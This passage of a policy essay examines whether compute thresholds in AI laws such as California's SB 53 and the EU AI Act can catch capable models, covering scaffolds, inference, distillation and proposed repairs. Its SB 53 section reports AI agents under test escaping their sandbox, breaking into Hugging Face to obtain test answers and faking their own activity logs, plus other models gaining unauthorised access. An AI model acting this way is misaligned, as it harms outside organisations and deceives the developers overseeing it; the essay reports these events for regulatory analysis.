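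Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, so each token takes less compute. Fourteen times the tokens therefore probably means less than fourteen times the FLOP, which would make the exchange of training compute for inference compute even more favorable.

A larger problem is that the analysis compares different models rather than the same model using more inference. The models that used 1.6 million tokens may also be newer or have had better reasoning training, in which case the exchange rate counts improvements in training as gains from inference. Ruiloba Portilla warns that the data are sparse and that most training figures for closed models are estimates.

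The exchange rate also varies by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. Each comparison rests on only two settings per model, but Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks. Longer thinking may therefore be least able to substitute for training compute on the difficult tasks that concern regulators most.

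### How far the exchange can go

In Ord's example of the danger to compute thresholds, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference. Ruiloba Portilla is less worried, because scores levelled off in every period studied and models with more training did better at any given number of tokens.

Ord accepts that current methods reach a plateau, so the disagreement is mostly about whether better methods will raise it. Some evidence suggests that they do. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, and in Ruiloba Portilla's data, the number of tokens a model could usefully spend generally grew over time.

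The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling and filtering, a common way for scaffolds to use inference. For example, AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, writes many candidate programs and discards those that fail the example tests. Davidson and colleagues report that a model with about 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidates beat a model with 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand.

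The larger model had used about 100 times as much training compute. The small model wrote 1,000 times as many candidates, but each took about a thirtieth as much compute, so its total inference compute was only about 33 times higher. Here, 33 times more inference compute replaced 100 times more training compute, a better rate than any in Ord's range. Programming suits this method because a computer can check the answers using little compute. Finding software flaws is often similar, since a scaffold can test whether a suspected flaw crashes the program.

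Cost is a weaker limit for someone who cares about only a few tasks. Ord points out that such a person could use 100,000 times the normal inference on them. The model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2×10^15 FLOP for an answer of 10,000 tokens, so 100,000 times as much is 2×10^20. A single H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would take about six days. An attacker looking for one flaw could afford that, even though doing the same for millions of users would be impossibly expensive.

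Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues, in reply to Ord, that prices are also falling. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year, although a different averaging method, with one outlier removed, gives 27.

The scaffolding figure in the table may also overstate the scaffold's contribution. LATS had a k above 10 but used about 80 times the inference compute. At Ord's rates, that much inference would be worth between 8 and 80 times the training compute even without a better scaffold, so it could account for most or all of the measured gain. Multiplying the k of LATS by a further factor for inference would count the same gain twice.

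### Putting the gain back into the weights

A developer can also train a model to reproduce what it previously achieved only with extra inference. Ord describes a loop in which a developer improves a model's results with more inference, trains a new model to match those results, and repeats. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero worked this way. Its network guided a search through thousands of positions, then learned to predict the moves the search chose.

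After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, the program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network still played at 3,055, the level of a professional. Ord thinks the same loop might work for language models but notes that no laboratory had yet shown this.

Training a model on data generated with a scaffold changes its weights, so a compute rule would count that training. The European rule would also count the inference used to generate the data, if the data is private. It is unclear how much of a scaffold's gain can be trained into the same model.

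Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, using competition mathematics and Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their scaffold had the model write many solutions independently, then combine them in stages into a final one. With 85 calls to the model, the scaffold solved 43.6 per cent of the problems. When they trained the same model on transcripts of the scaffold's successful runs, its accuracy in a single pass levelled off near 36 per cent.

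Changing more of the weights during training helped little, but switching to a model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. The larger model has about 2.4 times as many parameters, so if both saw the same amount of text, it took about 2.4 times as much compute to train. This ratio isn't a proper k, because the larger model had also learned from the scaffold's transcripts. The result still suggests that a developer may need a larger model to reproduce a scaffold's gain through training, and a compute rule would count the extra training compute.

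AlphaGo Zero improved enormously without that kind of switch, but over more than a thousand rounds of amplification and training. Gai and colleagues trained their model on a fixed set of transcripts, so their result doesn't rule out larger gains from repeated rounds.

### Where the conversion breaks down

A single k can be badly misleading because k varies so much by task. Toolformer's k was over 20 on factual questions but 1 on translation, where it did not improve significantly despite having a translation tool. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain from reasoning was four times as large on a mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. Extra training usually improves a model across many tasks, so a model with a k of 20 in mathematics is not equivalent overall to one trained with 20 times the compute.

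A very large k often reflects training more than the enhancement, since k can be high simply because ordinary training barely improves the score. Davidson and colleagues extended the trend for one mathematics benchmark and estimated a k of 1.2 million for fine-tuning combined with majority voting, in which the model submits its most common answer. For the 9×10^24 FLOP model, that is equivalent to about 10^31 FLOP of training compute. They considered some of these very large estimates implausible, and Epoch AI adds that the world may not have enough text for the training run such a figure implies.

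Even on one task, k depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain from a better training algorithm as a function of compute, f(C), and any single multiplier as the function's value at one level of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly distinguishes algorithms whose benefit depends on compute from those that help at every size, such as layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range). A k measured on a small model in 2023 may therefore be a poor estimate for a model near the threshold today.

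A regulator also cannot multiply the factors for different enhancements. Multiplying Toolformer's 20, chain of thought's 9 and the verifier's 26 gives 4,680, which would put the 9×10^24 model above 4×10^28. Davidson and colleagues expect the combined gain to be much lower than the product, because enhancements for the same task tend to overlap. In their figures for the model fine-tuned on scientific text, adding majority voting raised k from 5 to 6 on school maths and from 5 to 12 on a set of science questions. When AlphaCode's developers added six techniques one after another, the success rate rose from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent, but three of the additions lowered it slightly.

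Some tasks have no k, because no amount of training lets a bare model open a web page or run a program. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for many of the agents they studied.

Gai and colleagues prove that a gap of this kind can exist even when the task needs no outside tools. The task is like deciding whether any route leads from one junction to another in a city with N junctions joined by one-way streets. In the scaffolded system, the model only has to say whether a street runs directly from one junction to another. The scaffold explores outwards, keeping a list of the places it has reached and asking the model at most N² questions. The unscaffolded model receives the whole map and must answer after a chain of reasoning whose length grows only with the logarithm of the map's size.

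The proof relies on a language model having a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions, every problem such a model can solve in one pass belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. A short chain of reasoning doesn't take the model out of this class, because there are few enough possible chains of that length for a circuit to check them all at once, which adds only two layers.

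But finding a route is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, and most theorists believe that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NL. If they are right, no amount of training can make a model of this kind solve every map, although the simple scaffold can.

The theorem concerns maps of unlimited size, so a large enough model could still handle all maps up to any given size. It also doesn't apply to models that reason at length, as most frontier models now do. In one of Gai and colleagues' experiments, a small model had to solve arithmetic expressions that took 20 steps. When it learned to write out only the first few steps, it did far worse than the same model in a scaffold that checked each step, but when it learned to write out 19 or 20, it matched the scaffold without any increase in its size.

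For tasks that need tools, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agents instead of an agent and a bare model. For example, k for the start-up's system for finding software flaws would be measured against the same model in a simple coding agent. A tester would need to take models with different amounts of training, run each in the simple agent, and see which one matched the start-up's system. If even the strongest available model fell short, the test could give only a lower limit for k.

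## What California's threshold missed in 2026

Compute-equivalent gains show how a threshold could miss a capable model, but not that any threshold has done so. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its first year provided real cases. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and a state official said the law did not require a report. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the law's threshold. He blamed the compute threshold both for missing those models and for the lack of a required report on the break-in. The evidence supports him on the Claude models but, so far, not on the break-in.

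California's legislature had expected some danger from below the threshold. It found in SB 53 (text reproduced by ETO AGORA) that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need new legislation. The models that caused trouble in 2026, however, came from the largest companies, and some were at the frontier.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

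On 16 July, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents responsible were its own. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without a human telling them to (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Institute for Law & AI).

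SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office's later explanation concerned the type of incident, not the compute threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

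At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local takes "thresholds" to mean the level of threat that makes an incident reportable. She could equally have meant compute, since she was talking about companies and not incidents.

### Why the incident may not have been reportable

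SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the New York and Illinois laws use the same definitions. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial harm. The fourth requires no injury, but a frontier model must have used deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. It must also have done so outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

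Arnold and Llerena think the break-in might meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets all of them. In July they could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Mission Local reports that an investigation published in late August by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding makes it much easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it came after the emergency office had told legislators that the event fell short.

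The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* mistakenly reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability on a set task, and Arnold and Llerena know of no sign that its designers had planned for an attack on a real company. They conclude that the exclusion probably doesn't apply, and their reading fits the statute's wording better than KQED's.

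Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. An agent that can hack on its own is more dangerous than one that can't, but most improvements in capability add some danger. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in fell far short of the mass injury or damage the statute describes. They also object that officials often need the details in a report to decide whether an incident was serious enough to require one.

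The facts that emerged were disclosed voluntarily, and the METR and Redwood investigators had access only because OpenAI gave it to them. Their work covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits, but legislators removed the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The audits would not have started until 2030, too late to help here. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation.

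This outcome fits poorly with the law's purpose, even if OpenAI broke no rule. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks while policymakers are still unsure how strictly to regulate. A law with that purpose should collect evidence of a break-in by an unreleased frontier model.

### Whether the compute threshold kept it out

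McCandlish gives a different explanation, that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This could be true, because the rule on deception applies only to frontier models. If both of OpenAI's models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, the rule would not have covered them, however deceptive the agents were.

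McCandlish would need to know the training compute of OpenAI's models to establish this, but IT之家 reports no such figure. AI companies usually keep these numbers secret, and McCandlish concedes that Anthropic doesn't know its competitors'. Arnold and Llerena call both models frontier models and never mention compute as an obstacle. This is only weak evidence against McCandlish, because they may have assumed that OpenAI's leading models were large enough.

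To show how the two explanations differ in practice, the table lists what would have happened if California had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations or widened the definition of an incident to include break-ins at other companies.

| Version of SB 53 | If a model involved used more than 10^26 FLOP | If the models used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| As enacted | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
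| Lower compute threshold only | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Wider incident definition only | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Both changes | Reportable | Reportable |

Lowering the compute threshold alone would probably not have produced a report, because the incident definition was an obstacle whatever the models' size. The threshold was an additional obstacle only if the models were smaller than most people assumed.

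SB 53 also did not cover the year's other incidents, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to an earlier case involving a German website. Mission Local gives no compute figures for the models involved.

### Claude models below the threshold

The evidence about Claude is much stronger because it comes from the company that trained the models. On 4 December, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less, and they included models that advanced the frontier of AI capability.

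The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion that cites a clarification by McCandlish. SB 53 counts that later training too, so if the figure had covered only the initial run, the legal total might still have been above 10^26.

These are missed models as defined earlier, so SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases one. Anthropic also would not have to report that such a model had deceived its developers.

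Anthropic is probably still covered. McCandlish's statement covered only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the backslashN discussion, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. One such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer. Some models below California's threshold may also exceed the European one, as a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP would. McCandlish gave only an upper limit, so the number of Claude models in that range is not public.

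McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day by Anthropic's chief science officer, is consistent with this. It shows how the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models has fallen over time. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training and before reinforcement learning, so neither reinforcement learning nor a scaffold can improve it. More compute would also lower the loss, so the decline doesn't prove that training became more efficient. But most of the year's models stayed under 10^26 operations, which makes better training methods the most likely explanation.

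Before the disclosure, Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models each took about 3×10^26 FLOP in initial training. If McCandlish was referring to some of them, as Nesov now thinks, the guess was at least three times too high for those models. Nesov also estimates that improvements in training methods during 2026 had about the same effect as tripling compute. If so, a developer could now use 10^26 FLOP to match a model that once took 3×10^26. SB 53 applies only above 10^26 FLOP, so the new model would fall just outside the law.

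Some of this efficiency may come from a larger model. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the outputs of Mythos 5. A model trained this way benefits from compute that the European guidelines let a provider leave out of its total and that California's definition doesn't mention. Nesov is guessing from outside the company, but a low total can reflect the counting rules as well as better algorithms.

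The disclosure also showed how little outsiders knew about which models the law covered. Anyone relying on Nesov's earlier estimate would have thought SB 53 covered models that were actually below its threshold. Bauer-Kahan had complained in August that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and described its threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers, according to IT之家, which would match the European figure. The lower threshold would also cover every Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but not the 9×10^24 model from the earlier examples.

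McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This is partly an answer to critics. Two weeks earlier, the signatories of an open letter called the MisAnthropic Statement had accused Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", as *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported. The accusation fits this proposal poorly if the law would cover more of Anthropic's own models. But Anthropic can't confirm that the change would affect it most without knowing how much compute its competitors use.

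In another reply to the disclosure, backslashN worries that if frontier models need so little compute, international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters will not last long. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, since the strongest models may still need well over 10^26 operations.

OpenAI asked California for different changes. On 21 August it proposed that SB 53 should cover frontier models during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, and they would have to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These changes address the Hugging Face incident almost exactly, so each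 company proposed to close the gap that its own models had exposed. OpenAI's reported request leaves the 10^26 threshold unchanged.

The Next Web calls OpenAI the first major laboratory to seek changes to SB 53. That may be compatible with McCandlish's date of June, because IT之家 describes Anthropic's recommendation as about regulation in general, not as an amendment to the California law.

OpenAI's request drew suspicion because the company had opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and had supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said monitoring requirements could protect established companies by raising costs for smaller competitors, but added that the safeguards might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI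 had warned in 2025 that new firms often can't absorb compliance costs.

The objection has limited force while the threshold stays at 10^26. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler gave in 2024, a run of that size would cost about $70 million, more than most start-ups can spend on one model. Legislators have also used a revenue test to protect smaller companies. The California State Assembly described a $100 million test in 2025, and legislators raised it to $500 million for the heavier duties in the final law. Kimura's point would matter more if California lowered the threshold to 10^25 and applied the new monitoring rules to every developer above it. Anthropic's version avoids much of this problem by covering only large developers.

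Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, mocked OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 but welcomed the proposal. Calvin said that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers, and that it helps when OpenAI tells them so.

### The state's recommendations

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws, which led to the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the report's recommendations and lists no new compute figure among them. Under the recommendations, the state would set "baseline standards that all AI companies must follow", require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and widen incident reporting.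 It would also gain the power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

Wider incident reporting would address the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed, depending on what the legislature includes. Standards for "all AI companies" could go much further. Taken literally, the phrase would cover Claude models of any size and perhaps a start-up that builds a scaffold on a rented model. But the testing requirement is tied to the stages of a model's life, and a company that trains no models is involved only in the last one. A statute would have to specify who counts as an AI company and what it must test.

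The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. This definition would exclude a scaffold that rewrites itself, because the model's weights stay the same and no successor model is produced. The same release also refers to AI that can develop "more powerful versions of itself", which could cover a self-improving scaffold if "itself" means the whole system. The wording will determine whether the cap applies to any of the experiments described earlier, in which people usually chose the tasks and the rules for accepting changes.

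Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But the governor's office proposes a power to limit it, which the state might not use. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January 2027.

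In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26 operations. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because it gave the state several ways to act.

### Whether scaffolds caused any of the misses

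The Hugging Face incident involved scaffolds, since a model needs software around it to run commands and reach other computers. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, so a large amount of inference probably also contributed. The public accounts include no test of the same models in a simpler scaffold, so the scaffold's contribution is unknown. They also contain no sign that the scaffold had been rewriting itself.

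With a broader definition of an incident, SB 53 could have required OpenAI to report the break-in, provided that a model involved was above the compute threshold. The law covers only the company behind the model, and OpenAI both trained the models and ran the agents, so no downstream developer was involved. Even a large contribution from the scaffold would therefore not explain why the law required no report.

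California's threshold missed the Claude models because Anthropic trained them with less compute than the law specifies. A good scaffold may have raised some of the scores cited to call these models frontier models, but it could not have lowered the pretraining loss that Kaplan reports. Training efficiency is therefore the best-supported cause of the gap for Claude, and the incident definition is the best-supported cause for Hugging Face. No published case from SB 53's first year shows a miss caused by a scaffold.

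That absence is weak evidence, because SB 53 would not require a start-up to report that its scaffold had given a rented model dangerous new abilities. The incidents of 2026 became public because victims noticed them, companies chose to disclose them or journalists found them. KQED observes that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how many other companies have had similar incidents and kept quiet.

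Scaffolds could also contribute indirectly by helping AI systems find better training methods. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Hashim and colleagues cite a report suggesting that AI has already dramatically accelerated development at Anthropic. An AI research agent works inside a scaffold. If a better scaffold helps it discover a more efficient way to train, the next model may fall below the threshold, and its added capability may be counted as a gain in training efficiency even though a scaffold helped produce it. McCandlish's figures do not show how often this has happened.

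## Whether a compute threshold can be repaired

Lawmakers could try to repair a compute threshold by lowering it, counting more kinds of computation, adding rules on inference, or making developers test their models in stronger scaffolds. Some of these changes would bring missed models under the law and others would give regulators more information about missed systems, but none would reliably do both. The table applies each change to two examples: the model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP that performs like models above the European threshold, and the start-up's system for finding software flaws, built on a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP.

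| Repair | The 9×10^24 model | The start-up's system |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the European threshold to 5×10^24 | Covered | Not covered, since its base model already was |
| Count more kinds of computation | Covered if its developer left out enough computation before | Not covered |
| Declare inference budgets and test at several | Helps only if the duty applies below the threshold | The developer's tests may show part of the gain |
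| Test with strong scaffolds, and again after release | No duty to test | Found if the developer builds or hears of something similar |

### Lowering the threshold

Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could add a safety buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" for future enhancements. Suppose a regulator thinks that products built on models trained with 10^26 FLOP are becoming dangerous. With a tenfold buffer, it would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which leaves room for better scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning.

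The buffer wears out as these enhancements improve. If they improve by a factor of g each year, measured in equivalent training compute, a buffer of size B lasts t years:

t = log B / log g

If performance gains are threefold each year, as in the informal Anthropic estimate mentioned earlier, a buffer of 10 lasts log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. By then, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP performs as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP did at the start. The 9×10^24 model reaches the same level about five weeks later, but the law doesn't cover it. A buffer of 100 would last 4.2 years, but the threshold would have to start at 10^24 FLOP.

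This example is only an illustration. Heim and Koessler expect the gains from enhancements to be limited, and if those gains level off, a large enough buffer could last indefinitely. But better training methods use up the same buffer. If enhancements and training methods each brought a threefold gain every year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and a tenfold buffer would last about a year.

A lower threshold also covers many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 will exceed 10^25. Lowering California's threshold from 10^26 to the European 10^25, as Anthropic proposes for large developers, would therefore roughly double the number of models above it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that more than 200 models already exceed 10^23 FLOP,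 up from two in 2017.

Even current estimates of training compute are uncertain. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025 and 22 more that it could not rule out. Where developers had published too little, it often estimated training compute from benchmark scores. In a check against known figures, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI didn't use this method for reasoning models, because their scores also reflect extra inference. A regulator looking for missed models would have the same difficulty, since a high score could come from more training, more inference or a better scaffold.

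Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They wanted the regulator to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and thought 10^25 would cover too many older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wrote that drastically lowering the threshold to catch upgraded old models would overwhelm the regulator and still fail to identify the most capable models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models had a similar concern, and wrote the rules assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them.

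Some proposals for international agreements set much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The strictest, by Scher, would regulate training from 10^22 FLOP and prohibit it above 10^24, so training the 9×10^24 FLOP model would be illegal. It would also prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The start-up's scaffold search used 2×10^21 FLOP, a fiftieth of that limit, and probably wouldn't count as post-training because it changed no weights. Even a threshold low enough to ban most frontier models would not stop someone from improving a scaffold around an existing model.

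A threshold could also rise automatically as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler, and Erben and colleagues, discuss tying it to the largest training run, for example by keeping it a factor of 10 below. This would limit the number of covered models, but models below the threshold could become much more capable. If the threshold rose fourfold a year and enhancements brought a further threefold gain each year, the strongest models just below it would improve each year as if their training compute had grown 12-fold. That is acceptable for a law meant to study whichever models are most advanced, but it is a poor design for one meant to catch every model that can, say, break into a company's network.

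### Counting more computation

A developer can use a lot of computation that doesn't count towards the legal threshold. Epoch AI gives the example of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student benefits from the computation used to train both models and to generate the teacher's outputs, but rules typically count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute.

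Suppose the 9×10^24 model learned from a teacher trained with 5×10^25 FLOP. Adding the teacher's compute would bring the total to 5.9×10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold. The same rule would put every other student of that teacher above the threshold, including one that used only 10^22 FLOP and runs on a phone. A regulator could divide the teacher's compute among its students, but then each new student would lower the total for all the others without making any of them less capable.

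Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule that would count an operation if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. This includes the searches that AlphaGo Zero used to generate its own training games, which took about 540 times as much computation per move as training on the move did. It excludes the start-up's scaffold search, which does neither. Developers could also leave minor operations out of their detailed records if these came to less than 20 per cent of the total. The scaffold search is about 0.02 per cent of the 9×10^24 model's training compute, so developers could omit it under that allowance even if the rule counted it.

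Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the initial phase on large bodies of text, because scaling laws describe that phase and fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. They also thought it impractical to measure again after every round of fine-tuning, which is often done by downstream developers. The 1 per cent figure is now out of date. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20 per cent of total compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that year that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months.

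Even if a rule counted all of this compute, some of it would improve a model far more than the rest. Suppose reasoning training uses a tenth as much compute as the original run and has the same effect as tripling that run. A plain sum rises by only 10 per cent, so each FLOP of reasoning training would have to count 20 times for the sum to triple. If the start-up's search produced a scaffold worth a factor of 5 on the 9×10^24 model, each FLOP of the search would have to count 18,000 times. The regulator could only work out these weights by measuring how much each method improved the model, which would make the FLOP count unnecessary.

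Heim and Koessler considered a related measure called effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. They advised regulators not to use it yet. Researchers haven't agreed on which performance test to base it on, and outsiders might need confidential information to check a developer's figure.

Wider accounting would therefore help most with models missed because of distillation or similar methods. Epoch AI points out that updating the threshold from time to time could be enough if better pre-training algorithms were the only change. It doubts this will work while new training methods keep appearing and nobody knows how they interact.

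### Rules for inference

None of the thresholds Ansari reviewed counts inference. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 defence of thresholds, suggested that lawmakers could add it. The simplest way would be to add up all the inference a model performs, but that mostly measures how widely the model is used. A homework assistant with a hundred million users would soon exceed any threshold, while an attacker's single long run would add very little to a model's total. The compute used on one task is more informative, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that developers rarely publish it and that its relation to capability is less well understood than training compute's.

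Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes three rules that avoid a single inference threshold:

- A provider would declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call to the model.
- It would run its tests for dangerous capabilities at several budgets, including that maximum.
- For high-risk uses, it would keep full logs of the model's reasoning and show them to auditors on request.

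The motivating example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with training compute that Caparelli Piochi puts at about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold. Testing at several budgets would help show what such a model can do. But Caparelli Piochi suggests adding the rules to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, whose safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. If the new tests went into that chapter, DeepSeek-R1 would still be exempt unless the Commission designated it or the tests had a separate trigger.

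The rules have a different weakness when applied to systems, because a scaffold can call a model many times. If the declared maximum is 50,000 tokens per call and a scaffold makes 1,000 calls, it can use 50 million tokens on one task without exceeding the maximum. A test at 50,000 tokens may not reveal what the system can do with a thousand times as many. Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls, and that the combined inference can far exceed the model's training compute. That can be true of many users' tasks added together but is unlikely to be true of one task, since a model with 100 billion active parameters would have to process 45 trillion tokens to use 9×10^24 FLOP.

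The company that runs the model can best verify a declared budget. Caparelli Piochi would have it sign the technical specification of its service and keep logs that an auditor could inspect. These records would show the limit on each call and perhaps how many calls a customer made, but not necessarily what the customer's scaffold did with the answers. A customer could also spread the work over several accounts or several companies' models.

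Cloud companies could check some of this, as proposals for monitoring training already suggest. Ansari notes that inference is harder to monitor than training because a provider handles huge numbers of small requests, many sent by programs, instead of a few customers reserving chips for months. Checking individual requests also intrudes more on users' privacy.

Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference, and found that the technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial use. The ratings assume a cooperative company and users of limited skill, and none of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, though a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two.

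Most of these checks don't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own chips. There is no service to inspect, and the developer can't enforce a maximum budget after release. For these models, Caparelli Piochi asks only that developers disclose the information in the model card, the document published with a model. Even if a developer truthfully reports tests at 50,000 tokens, a user could run the model for a week and use far more.

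Logged reasoning can also be inaccurate, wherever the model runs. Experiments have found that the steps a model writes down can differ from what led to its answer. Caparelli Piochi accepts that the logs are useful only as far as they reflect the underlying computation, and that researchers haven't solved this problem.

### Testing with stronger scaffolds

Another approach keeps the threshold and requires developers of covered models to investigate those models' capabilities more thoroughly. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, already does much of this. The code is voluntary and gives companies one way to comply with the AI Act's systemic-risk duties. The chapter concerns models, not systems, but signatories accept that they should consider other software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can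 reasonably foresee them.

Before release, a signatory must test its model with elicitation that is at least state of the art. Examples include changing the scaffold, the tools and the amount of inference. The testers must do at least two things:

- match the ability of the relevant attackers to get the most out of the model
- match the scaffolds and tools that people are expected to use with it

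The expected uses include products the developer is planning or considering. They also include products built on similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

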